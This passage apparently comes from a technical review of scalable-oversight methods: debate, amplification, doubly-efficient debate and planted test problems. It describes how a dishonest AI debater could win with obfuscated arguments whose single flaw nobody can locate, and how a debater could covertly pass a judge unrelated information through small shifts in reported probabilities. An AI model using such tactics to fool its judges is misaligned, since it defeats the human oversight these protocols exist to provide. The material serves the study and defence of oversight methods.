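Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example itself would defeat debate, because the two arguments look very different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the proof of the test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The judge would then treat the opponent's failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof, but give no weight to the honest debater's failure to find a factor. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that resemble the dishonest one.

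In her 2025 comment, Barnes attributed the difference to what the debaters know. The proof of the primality test is shorter, and it also uses concepts that let a mathematician quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right. If the proof had a flaw, the debaters would know which branch to follow. They have no such concepts for the intervals. A debate protocol that could distinguish these two situations would let judges trust some arguments that are both large and fragile. It still wouldn't help with knowledge that can't be supported by any argument people can understand.

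In the 2024 discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Barnes suggested that obfuscation may be possible only in special circumstances that people can learn to recognise. An obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors, since any interval might contain one, but it may often be hard in other subjects, and people may be able to tell when it is hard. She proposed trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing to see whether something prevents it.

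She also mentioned a difficult case for this hope, a model that has learned to translate a language from text in that language alone. The evidence for a translation is scattered across all its training text, so the model has no compact argument for it. But she thought even there it might be hard to build a lie that didn't soon contradict itself.

Irving replied that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common, arising whenever someone asks for the best example of something. Alice searches for a while and offers the best answer she has found, knowing that a longer search would probably turn up a better one. Bob can't name a better answer yet either, but with more computing time he can usually find one and win. Developers can therefore give each side extra time in turn and see whether the result changes.

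This doesn't work for factoring because of what Irving called the "extremely wide gap between nothing and finding a prime factor." Someone looking for a hotel finds slightly better ones as the search goes on, but someone who has tried a trillion possible factors of RSA-2048 has found nothing, and doubling the time makes no practical difference. Irving hopes that gaps this wide always come with some extra structure that a debater can exploit. With factoring, a debater can multiply two primes to make a new number whose factors only that debater knows, and use it to test the opponent. Nobody has proved that something similar is possible for every wide gap.

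By 2025 Barnes had become less sure of her recipe. She thought it plausible that the recipe fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. But she didn't consider the problem solved, and there has been little evidence to settle it. Irving agreed with her assessment and added that later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscation. The lack of obfuscated arguments in those experiments is therefore weak evidence of how often a capable dishonest debater could produce them.

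### Whether RSA-2048 is still out of reach

The example depends on factoring being too hard for both debaters, and AI has recently made factoring easier. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a number with 896 binary digits (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found a cheaper way to factor numbers with 1,024 binary digits (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed RSA-2048, which has 2,048 binary digits, as unbroken on 1 December and estimated that factoring it would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896. The site attributes the year's records to better engineering, not new mathematics.

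The situation became less clear days later, on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had helped researchers find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish the methods.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued an advisory on 2 December, and outside experts have tried to work out from it what is affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, thinks it points to elliptic curves, a different family of methods from RSA, and thinks RSA might still be safe for a while. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the NSA's earlier guidance already recommended the algorithms that Valsorda takes to be safe. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography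 Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. As of 6 December, nobody had publicly said which algorithm was affected, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto* (Ferris, 2026).

Nobody is publicly known to have factored RSA-2048, but someone may have kept a faster method secret. If that method is only somewhat faster, the example works again with a longer number. Going from 896 to 2,048 binary digits makes factoring billions of times harder, while the Miller–Rabin test takes only about 12 times as long with ordinary multiplication.

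A polynomial-time factoring method would be more serious, because both debaters could then factor numbers of any practical length and the honest one would show the judge a factor. The example would then need a different problem, in which it is easy to know that a flaw exists but hard to find it.

Cryptographic hash functions, which turn long messages into short codes, offer a similar example. Suppose a function turns every message of 512 binary digits into a code of 256. There are far more messages than codes, so some messages must share a code, but with a good hash function nobody can find two that do. A dishonest debater can claim that no two messages share a code, and split this into claims that each particular pair has different codes. An enormous number of those claims are false, but they are only about one in 10<sup>77</sup> of the total, so random checks are as useless as they are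 for factoring. A judge would probably see through this argument too, since the honest debater only has to point out that there are more messages than codes.

The calculation about random checks applies to any large argument with few flaws if the debaters can't tell where to look. It doesn't depend on cryptography, and the physics debates involved no secret primes. A fast method for factoring would therefore remove only one example of the problem. Solving the whole class would require a fast method for every problem in NP, which would let a debater find any flaw that a judge could quickly recognise.

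## Amplification when nobody can answer the subquestions

In the debates described so far, a dishonest debater built the flawed argument to win. Amplification has no debaters, and the person who splits up the question wants the right answer, but the same problem can arise.

When a reader of Barnes and Christiano's report asked why obfuscation would matter for amplification, Barnes replied briefly that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. She added that people can't always tell such a tree of questions, which gives a wrong answer, from a good tree that gives the right one unless they unpack the whole tree. She planned a longer post, but another reader who later looked for it couldn't find it, so the details below are based on how amplification works.

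### How a guess becomes training data

In the earlier example of choosing between two public transit designs, Christiano and colleagues split the question into usefulness, cost and risks, and then split those further. One of the smaller questions is how often the system will be out of service or delayed. Suppose design B will cause chronic delays, and the model has learned nothing that would let it predict them. A round then goes as follows.

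1. The person asks copies of the model about costs, usefulness and delays, one question at a time.
2. The copy that gets the question about delays has no good basis for an answer. It gives the usual answer to such questions, that delays will be no worse than on similar lines.
3. The person sees that B is cheaper and apparently no less reliable, and she answers "B". Her reasoning is sound, given what the copies told her.
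4. Because human time is scarce, a second model learns to imitate her choices and answers many more questions in the same way.
5. In the step called distillation, the main model learns to give the final answers directly. Its training data pairs the original question with the answer "B".

The error enters at step 2 and becomes invisible at step 5, because the training pair leaves out the question about delays. The model now answers "B" immediately. In a later round, someone may ask which of ten cities should get a construction grant, and "B" becomes one input to a larger answer.

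Later training can correct the guess if the question about delays comes up on its own, because the person would then split it too, perhaps into questions about capacity and past breakdowns. If the model can answer those, a better answer replaces the guess, and the answers to larger questions improve in turn. If it can't, the new answer is also built from guesses. Christiano and colleagues point out that amplification has no external measure of a good answer, only the way the person combines the subanswers. This means nothing else in training would reveal the mistake.

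The model could report how confident it is, but even perfectly accurate confidence may not be enough. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 subanswers, each with a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all are right depends on how the errors are related.

| How the errors are related | Chance that all 100 subanswers are right |
|---|---|
| Either all are wrong or none are | 99% |
| Each error is independent of the others | 37% |
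| Exactly one is always wrong | 0% |

The last row has the same structure as the obfuscated argument in formal logic, where exactly one leaf was false. The person sees the same hundred figures in all three cases. To tell them apart, she would need to know how errors in different parts of the tree are connected, and no single copy sees enough of the tree to work that out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives this as a reason to doubt that amplification or debate can supervise AI systems doing alignment research, since existing protocols can't recombine subtasks whose answers are uncertain and correlated. It adds that many of the subtasks would still need judgement, so splitting up the work may not produce pieces that are easy to check.

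### Who looks for the error

Debate and amplification divide the work differently.

| | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the decomposition | The person, or a model that imitates her | The debater who defends the claim |
| Who answers the subquestions | Separate copies of the model | A debater trained to defend one answer to the main question |
| Who looks for the error | Nobody, unless the person asks a question as a check | The opposing debater |
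| What checking costs | Another call to the model for each check | A second debater for the whole debate, and a judge's verdict |

In amplification, nobody chooses subquestions because they are hard to answer, so bad trees should be rarer than in a debate with a skilled dishonest debater. Similarly, Barnes told Filan that if there are false arguments that people find persuasive, debate will run into them, whereas amplification might avoid them by luck. But amplification can miss simple mistakes that an opponent would find immediately.

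The training method also matters. In the 2018 experiments, the model only learned to predict answers. Christiano and colleagues expected that in many real applications, developers would train the model to maximise a reward based on the judgements of the person and her helpers. That would bring back some of the pressure found in debate, because the model would get a higher reward for any answer that the person and her helpers overrate.

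### Early experiments

Unanswerable subquestions could hardly arise in the 2018 experiments. In one puzzle, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to say where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. A program splits 40 steps into two sets of 20, then into sets of 10, and so on down to single steps, whose results it can look up. Christiano and colleagues chose the training questions so that every subquestion was also reasonably likely to appear in training. A wrong answer at one level could therefore be corrected using answers from the level below.

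Small errors still passed upwards. At each level, the program and its helpers were slightly less accurate than the model alone was one level down, because each correct answer required several correct subanswers. Some decompositions also included simple checks. In the puzzle about the shortest route through a network, the program queried the model for the first point on the route and returned a question mark instead of an answer if that point wasn't next to the start. A person comparing transit designs has no such test for a forecast of delays.

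OpenAI tried a messier task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), training GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, repeating until one summary was left. People compared pairs of summaries from individual steps, judging them only against the text the model had been given at that step, which could itself consist of summaries. Collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per comparison.

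For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries from any individual step because they contained errors from every level. Training on the full tree worked no better than training on only the first group of passages and their combined summary.

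One error shows that a subquestion can lack the information needed to answer it. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand, and the model wrote that he wanted to marry her. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted a dance. Anyone working one level up would see a fluent sentence about a proposal and have no reason to doubt it, though a suspicious reader could trace it back to the passage. Wu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a romance builds up through small details across many chapters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the summaries omit the romance and contain no false sentence to trace.

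This was the early experiment with the better chance of exposing obfuscation, because raters who had read the books could recognise a bad result even if every step looked fine. But a reader with the book could locate the errors the raters found. Wu and colleagues also never distilled the tree into a single model, so they didn't test what happens when a model learns whole-book answers that contain hidden mistakes.

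### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on decomposition aims to make models more capable. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a small model learned from filtered examples of a much larger model splitting up tasks and delegating the parts to models. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that splitting tasks to unlimited depth gives exponentially more computing power, while a fixed depth gives no advantage over a single model. It also warns that mistakes in subtasks may corrupt the final answer as the depth grows, though ordinary step-by-step reasoning carries the same risk. In its design, each call returns an answer and discards the working, which keeps errors in the working away from other calls but also removes evidence that a human checker would want.

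Two experiments in 2026 did involve people, who shared the subtasks with a model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average and rated its confidence in its answer to each. The 20% of subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8 went to people recruited online. The model then combined all the answers. The researchers tested this on 191 questions on which the model was least confident. The results varied greatly by subject.

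| Questions | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Long texts (QuALITY) | +25 |
| Expert-level exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 |
| Looking up facts (FACTS Search) | +10 |
| Detecting deception (three sets) | 0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 |

These figures come from few questions, including only about 15 from GPQA Diamond. The largest gain, on QuALITY, also provides little evidence about human oversight because only 0.5% of the subtasks went to people.

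The deception questions are more informative. In one conversation, the model created subtasks about the gardening advice an AI had given, but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people could have answered every subtask correctly without getting closer to answering the real question. The model's confidence in its overall answers to deception questions was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. If its confidence in subtasks is equally unreliable, people who are sent only the low-confidence ones will miss many of the mistakes.

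In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the subtasks relevant by having Google's Gemini state the overall goal and explain how each subtask served it. They used 3,957 questions related to AI safety and took the most common answer among three raters. Gemini answered each subtask several times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how often the answers agreed, so a mistake it made every time would receive the highest confidence. Raters saw confident answers already filled in and could change them.

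The raters' overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with it. But on questions that Gemini got wrong on its own, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On CulturalBench, a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared separate conditions and can't show that the assistance caused the change. Still, we would expect this pattern if people accept confident wrong subanswers, as the person choosing a transit design did.

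Neither experiment could have exposed obfuscation itself, because the decompositions were small enough for a person to read in full and no model learned from the combined answers. A proper test, which none of the experiments described here ran, would use questions with known answers and decompositions far too large to read. Some decompositions would contain subquestions the model can't answer, and people would try to identify those decompositions with the model's help.

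### Whether factored cognition can scale

Barnes's argument assumes that a good tree exists and is about whether anyone could recognise it. A critique from early 2021 argued that people might be unable to find good trees for hard problems at all. It compared a tree of people who each have an hour with one person who thinks for a hundred years. Both split problems into smaller ones, but the person with a hundred years can switch between asking and answering millions of times, using each answer to ask a better question next. Each person in the tree gets excellent answers to only a few questions, and has to choose most of them before she understands the problem well.

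The critique illustrates this with a simple model in which each answer increases a person's understanding by a fraction *c*, so *t* answers multiply it by (1 + *c*)<sup>*t*</sup>. If each answer adds 10%, twenty answers multiply understanding by about seven. If each adds only 0.01%, a million answers multiply it by more than 10<sup>43</sup>. The person could ask her helpers which question to ask next, but finding the best question may be about as hard as solving the problem.

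Helpers can also pass on only what they can write down, so they can't hand over a skill that takes many examples to learn. A helper may discover something that matters more to the whole problem than the answer she was supposed to find, and never mention it. In a 2018 experiment, programmers each worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed their code to someone who hadn't seen it before. They solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

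Debate avoids much of this difficulty because a capable debater supplies the decomposition and the judge only has to follow it. The critique presented debate as more promising for this reason. But a dishonest debater can supply a bad decomposition.

Christiano and colleagues argued in 2018 that human organisations often do much better than individuals, and that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people because they have no conflicting interests. The success of organisations shows that many problems can be split up, but a single subquestion that nobody can answer or split further may make the whole decomposition fail.

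A better reply to the critique is that a large enough tree could try vast numbers of decompositions and wouldn't need to reason like one person. If each person consults two others, a tree with 99 levels below the first person contains about 10<sup>30</sup> people. Amplification could imitate this tree in 99 rounds if every round added one level perfectly, or in about 10,000 rounds if imperfect learning made the process a hundred times slower. The critique had excluded this kind of brute-force search over decompositions.

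The reply makes it more plausible that a very large tree contains a good decomposition, but it doesn't answer Barnes. Nobody could unpack a tree of that size, and searching through many decompositions works only if something can recognise a good one. If bad decompositions return answers as confident as those from good ones, a longer search also gives the person more chances to pick a wrong answer that looks right.

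## Doubly-efficient debate, where the whole argument is written out

In amplification, a person can't tell a good decomposition from a bad one without reading the whole tree, which nobody has time to do. Doubly-efficient debate gives that work to the debaters. One AI system writes out every step of its argument, an opponent looks for a mistake, and the judge checks only the disputed step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that an honest debater can win this game with little more computing than it takes to solve the problem. The method is called doubly efficient because it limits both the honest debater's work and the judge's.

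### One disputed step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She gives a model a plan: search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their results statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement, and the plan may call for thousands of such judgements. Alice defends an answer and Bob disputes it in a debate with three steps.

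1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down everything she does. Wherever the plan calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and to the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge reads those lines and checks the step. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

During training, Alice and Bob learned to predict human judgements, so their predictions require no human time. Only the third step needs a real person. If the task takes *T* steps, the work required is as follows.

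| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Human judgements | At most one, however large *T* is |
| Judge's other work | Grows with the length of one question to a person, times log *T* |
| Honest debater's computing | Grows with *T* log *T* |
| Dishonest debater's computing | No limit |

The factor of log *T* comes from keeping track of positions in the text, and it is only about 20 for a million steps.

Alice can propose and justify a plan herself, so the researcher doesn't have to supply one. Checking her justification then becomes part of the task. The protocol now applies to any answer supported by a written argument that people could check given enough time, which keeps it within the MA limit described earlier.

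Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't have the judge look things up in a long text. Alice states the intermediate result at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half. Narrowing a million steps down to one takes about 20 rounds. This resembles the prime-counting game, except that Bob can redo the work himself, so he always knows which half to choose.

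### Why obfuscation fails here

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps doesn't follow from the lines it depends on. Bob carries out the same plan and compares his text with hers until they differ. Everything before that point matches, so the first difference must be a mistake. This works whether the text contains one false step or thousands. Random checks would probably miss a single flaw among a million steps, but Bob finds it every time, with about as much work as solving the problem takes.

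An obfuscated argument relies on claims that neither debater can evaluate. In the debate about RSA-2048, the dishonest debater could deny that an interval contained a prime factor without testing any number in it. Under the new rules, that debater would have to write out a division for every number in the interval, which no computer could finish. The honest debater would only have to write out the Miller–Rabin test, which takes about 2,000 squarings of large numbers. If a dishonest debater falsified a squaring, the opponent could rerun the test in less than a second and point to the error.

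The protocol can therefore handle arguments that are both large and fragile, as long as someone can write them out in full. A formal proof in Lean similarly spells out every step, though a program checks them all.

The guarantee depends on both debaters predicting human judgement very accurately. If Bob shares Alice's mistaken belief about what people would say, he won't challenge a step that relies on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that AI systems may not be able to predict this accurately, and they leave open whether debate still works if the people themselves are wrong about some of the questions.

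### Judgements that differ from person to person

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat a judgement as the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes. Alice might write that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in a study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

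If nobody objects, the text still needs a yes or a no to continue. Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. If the result is at most 0.75, the answer is yes. Neither debater can steer the outcome, because the result is random as long as one of them picks randomly.

Small errors in these probabilities can build up over a long task. To limit this, the theorem requires the task to be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that

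change in the chance of a final "yes" < *K* × largest change in the probability of any one judgement.

If *K* is 2 and every estimate is within one percentage point of the truth, the final probability is off by less than two points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a yes-or-no survey in the conference version of the paper. Small errors in people's answers barely change the average, but a single error reverses the result if the question is whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. With 100 answers, each with an independent 1% chance of being recorded wrongly, the odd-or-even result is right only about 57% of the time.

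The number of human judgements grows with *K*², and the honest debater's computation grows with *K*² × *T* log *T*. *K* can be about as large as *T*, but the judge saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*, which is 1,000 for a task of a million steps. The honest side then wins at least 60% of debates. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict raises this to about 98%.

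These judgement counts don't grow with the length of the task, but they can still be very large. For *K* = 1, the formula in the proof requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Proofs like this rarely aim for the smallest possible constants, so fewer judgements might be enough. Developers could also accept a much rougher comparison, but the theorem would then no longer apply.

The tolerance for small errors also lets Alice pass the judge information unrelated to the question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can do this by slightly shifting its reported probabilities, and still win. Each shift reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their partial remedy is to look for errors that persist over many rounds, which gives the judge more work.

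### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little the judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict.

For many problems, the number of bits the judge must read is close to log<sub>2</sub> *n*, where *n* is the length of the question in bits. It can't be lower if the answer depends on every bit of the question. A judge who reads *q* bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can read fewer than 2<sup>*q*</sup> different positions across all possible debates. Those positions must include every bit of the question, or the judge could miss a change that reverses the answer.

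The matching method closely resembles the three-step protocol. Suppose a circuit of simple logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes the number of a gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, then the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3 bits.

| Gates in the circuit | Bits the judge reads |
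|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 23 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 43 |

According to the paper, the judge reads about 20 bits for a question a million bits long, however hard the problem. That figure is a minimum, and the exact number depends on the size of the circuit, but even a trillion gates require only 43 bits. Letting the judge choose bits at random barely reduces the number.

The same trick can shorten the judge's work in any debate. Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have made, and Bob points to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a small multiple of log *n* bits. For the hardest of these problems, however, the debaters must be all-powerful, as in the 2018 theorem. It is an open question whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power. The scarce resource in these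 protocols is therefore the debaters' computing power rather than human time.

### Why the protocol needs an opponent

Cryptographers have other ways for a powerful, untrusted system to convince a weak checker, and some need no opponent. The PCP theorem shows that a system can encode a proof so that the checker can meaningfully check it by reading only three randomly chosen bits.

Such methods usually turn the question into equations, where zero stands for no and one for yes, and then test the equations at other values. This works for a computer program whose code is available, but a person can't answer a question that is partway between two others. A theorem relativises if it still holds when everyone can consult a black box, such as human judgement, without seeing how it works. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute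 argued in 2025 that a result about such proofs must relativise to matter for AI safety. The three-bit theorem and the best-known similar theorems don't relativise, but debate does, because the judge only asks the black box ordinary questions.

A single false answer is very hard to catch without an opponent. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) explains that a cheating system can falsify one answer from the black box and do everything else correctly, so the checker may have to verify every answer.

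Chen and colleagues avoid this problem for robust tasks, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. A false result then requires many false answers, so random checks will find one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this more efficient by returning the system to a saved state between questions, so that it can't adapt its later answers to earlier ones. In the paper's test, the black box was a digit classifier like the one in the 2018 debate experiment. The checker consulted it about 76 times, while the largest task used it 67 million times.

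Checking without an opponent can also work for fragile arguments if the black box has a suitable structure. Chen and colleagues have a method for black boxes that are simple polynomials, and *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* has one for black boxes that digitally sign their answers. Neither suits human judgement well, because polynomials again require in-between values that nobody can ask a person for, and signatures would require people to give every answer themselves. Doubly-efficient debate works for many fragile arguments without either condition. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful, which nobody can be sure of. But their approach and Guan and colleagues' share the main drawback of doubly-efficient debate, which is that some system has to carry out the whole task in a form that can be checked.

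### A thousand steps that become a million

Writing out the whole argument adds the most work when a model's own steps are much larger than the steps a person can check. If a model solves a task in 1,000 steps and each takes another 1,000 smaller steps to explain, doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out all one million smaller steps.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this situation with two black boxes, one for human judgement and one for what the model has learned. Each returns yes, no or "I don't know". The model's box gives the same answer as the human one wherever people have an answer, and also answers some questions people can't. Any answer it gives can be expanded into a longer series of steps that people can judge.

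This suggests a recursive debate with two levels.

1. Alice writes out the model's own 1,000 steps.
2. Bob points to one that he thinks is wrong.
3. Alice expands that step into 1,000 steps that a person could judge.
4. Bob points to one of those.
5. The judge checks it.

Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With a third level of the same size, she would write 3,000 instead of a billion.

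The plan fails at the second step if the model's box would also have answered "I don't know". Alice can still fill in all 1,000 answers and arrange them so that exactly one is false, without knowing which. Bob may be certain that her conclusion is wrong, just as a debater can be certain that RSA-2048 has factors without knowing them, but he doesn't know which step to challenge. He can only find it reliably by expanding the steps himself.

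| What Bob does | Steps he works through | Chance that he challenges the false step |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the false step | 2,000 | 100% |
| Guesses | 2,000 | 0.1% |
| Expands 100 steps, then chooses | About 101,000 | About 10% |
| Expands every step | About 1,001,000 | 100% |

Alice still writes only 2,000 steps, so reliably refuting her lie now takes about 500 times as many steps as telling it. Holding more debates doesn't help, because Bob would need about 1,000 guesses on average to find the false step, and expanding one step in each of 1,000 debates also comes to a million steps.

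Doubly-efficient debate removes the imbalance by making Alice write out the million steps too. For larger trees, neither side has enough compute to do this. Li and colleagues note that the protocol can settle a whole tree of subclaims with one human judgement, but the compute required grows with the number of leaves, which they call infeasible in most cases. In Ought's five-level example, the judge would read one answer out of ten billion, and the debaters would have to produce them all.

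### Learned shortcuts

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the extended Church–Turing thesis to argue that it should be possible to break everything a model knows into human-sized steps. The thesis is a widely held assumption that any ordinary computer can simulate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. If human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, a version of that reasoning that humans can judge should exist and be at most polynomially longer.

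That helps little in practice, because even squaring the number of steps turns 1,000 into a million and a million into a trillion. The gap is likely to be widest for shortcuts that a model learned from a lot of data, such as Barnes's rules of thumb. A language model may apply such a rule in a few steps, while an argument for it that humans can judge might be as long as the trillions of words in the training data.

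The forecast of chronic delays on a transit line has the same difficulty. During training, each city's record changed the model's network slightly, but training left no list of the records that mattered. To defend the forecast under doubly-efficient debate, Alice would have to reconstruct the case from the records and, at every step, give reasons a human could judge for why each city is or isn't comparable.

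She might have to do this for every new forecast. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that developers could drop the debate after training and use the model's opening answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead keep running the debate, without human judges, when people use the model, and trust an answer only if the opponent finds no flaw. In the example with a million steps, each answer would take about 1,000 times as many steps as it would from an unconstrained system.

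## Two unfinished repairs: planted test problems and readable assumptions

Two other proposals are meant to counter obfuscation without requiring debaters to write out every step. One lets the honest debater test whether the opponent can solve the subproblems its argument depends on. The other turns what a model would learn from data into written assumptions that debaters can cite.

### Testing a fresh copy of the opponent

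In the two-level debate described earlier, Alice gives 1,000 answers without knowing any of them, and Bob can't tell which one is false. But by giving the answers, Alice implies that she knows them, and Bob can attack that claim without finding the false answer. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving suggested that he could do this with a problem he made up himself.

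1. Alice writes out her steps and their answers.
2. Bob either challenges a step, as before, or makes up a problem of the same kind. He makes it together with a trapdoor, a piece of secret information that lets him solve it easily.
3. If he makes one up, he puts it to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate.
4. If the copy answers wrongly, Bob can move the debate to that problem. Alice has to break the copy's answer into smaller steps, and the trapdoor tells Bob which of them is false.
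5. If the copy answers correctly or says that it doesn't know, Bob has to go back and challenge one of Alice's original steps.

This works well for factoring. Alice has denied that any interval contains a factor of RSA-2048. Bob picks two secret primes about the size of the unknown ones, multiplies them, and asks the fresh copy which of ten intervals contains the smaller factor of the result. If the copy denies all ten, exactly one denial is false and Bob knows which. Each time the debate divides that interval, he can choose the part containing his prime, until the judge can check it with a single division. With RSA-2048, he would have had to guess. If the copy names an interval at random, it has a one in ten chance of being right, and a one in 1,000 chance of being right about three such numbers.

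The method requires that Bob can produce a problem together with its solution, and that the copy can't distinguish his problem from those that come up in real debates. Factoring meets the second requirement only if Bob chooses his primes carefully. Suppose he multiplies 10,007 by 10,009. The result, 100,160,063, is one less than 10,008 squared, so anyone who looks near its square root finds both factors immediately. The same trick works on 300-digit primes that are equally close together. A copy that learned to spot such numbers could answer them correctly, or admit that it can't factor them, and Alice could go on bluffing about RSA-2048.

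### Problems that nobody can plant

Brown-Cohen and Irving found a counterexample in cryptographic hash functions, such as the one described earlier that turns 512 binary digits into a code of 256. Given the first 256 digits, the problem is to find another 256 that make the code all zeros. Bitcoin miners solve an easier version, in which only some of the code's digits have to be zero. Checking a proposed solution takes an instant. But to plant a problem like this, Bob would have to find both halves of the input himself, and each attempt has about a one in 10<sup>77</sup> chance of giving all zeros, so planting the problem is as hard for him as solving it is for Alice.

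A small change makes planting easy. The problem now supplies the first 256 digits and a target code, and the task is to find an ending that produces that target. Bob picks a beginning and an ending at random, runs the function, and uses the output as the target. He then has a solution, and nobody who hasn't seen his ending can feasibly distinguish his target from a random code.

| Problem | How Bob can plant one |
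|---|---|
| Factor a large number | Pick two primes, then multiply them |
| Find an ending that gives a code of all zeros | No feasible way |
| Find an ending that gives a stated code | Pick the ending, then state the code it gives |
| Find values that satisfy a list of logical conditions | Pick the values, then write conditions that they satisfy |
| Find a group in a network whose members are all linked | Pick the group, then add the missing links |

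Where planting works, Bob chooses the answer first and then adjusts the question to fit it, but with the all-zeros problem he can't adjust the code. Brown-Cohen and Irving offer this difference only as a possible explanation, because being free to adjust the question doesn't guarantee that the adjusted question will look natural. In general, they don't know how Bob should choose his answers so that his questions resemble those in real debates.

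They also tried a general rule that would always let Bob plant a problem. The rule requires every question to come up in debates about as often as its opposite. Suppose the questions are about routes that connect two towns without passing through any place twice. Bob draws a route at random and counts its roads. If there are 20 or fewer, he asks whether a route of at most 20 roads exists. If there are more, he asks whether a route of more than 20 roads exists. Either way, his route proves that the answer is yes.

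Brown-Cohen and Irving rejected the rule because an honest Alice who can answer every question about short routes would face tests about long ones that she could not pass. A computer can find the shortest route quickly, but finding the longest is NP-hard.

The all-zeros problem proves that planting can fail, but it doesn't show a dishonest debater winning as a result. In the debate about RSA-2048, Bob knows from the Miller–Rabin test that Alice is wrong. In the all-zeros problem, a suitable ending exists for about 63% of beginnings, but nobody has a quick way to tell whether a particular beginning has one, so an honest debater wouldn't know which answer to defend. A stronger counterexample would be a question that a debater can answer but that naturally breaks down into hard subproblems nobody can plant. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked readers to look for a problem that breaks down this way.

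### When the copy says it doesn't know

One reader asked why the copy wouldn't answer "I don't know". Even without having seen the debate, it would notice that it doesn't know the factors of Bob's number. But that answer might not be evidence that Alice is bluffing. If she had made RSA-2048, she would know its factors but still couldn't factor a number Bob had made. If the copy does answer "I don't know", the rules above require Bob to return to the original argument, where he can only guess.

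The obvious remedy is to count "I don't know" against Alice whenever the planted problem is about as hard as the disputed one. Brown-Cohen and Irving replied that this would need an argument linking the difficulty of the two problems, and that they didn't know a useful way to formalise such a similarity. By then they had found a different protocol with better properties, which became prover-estimator debate.

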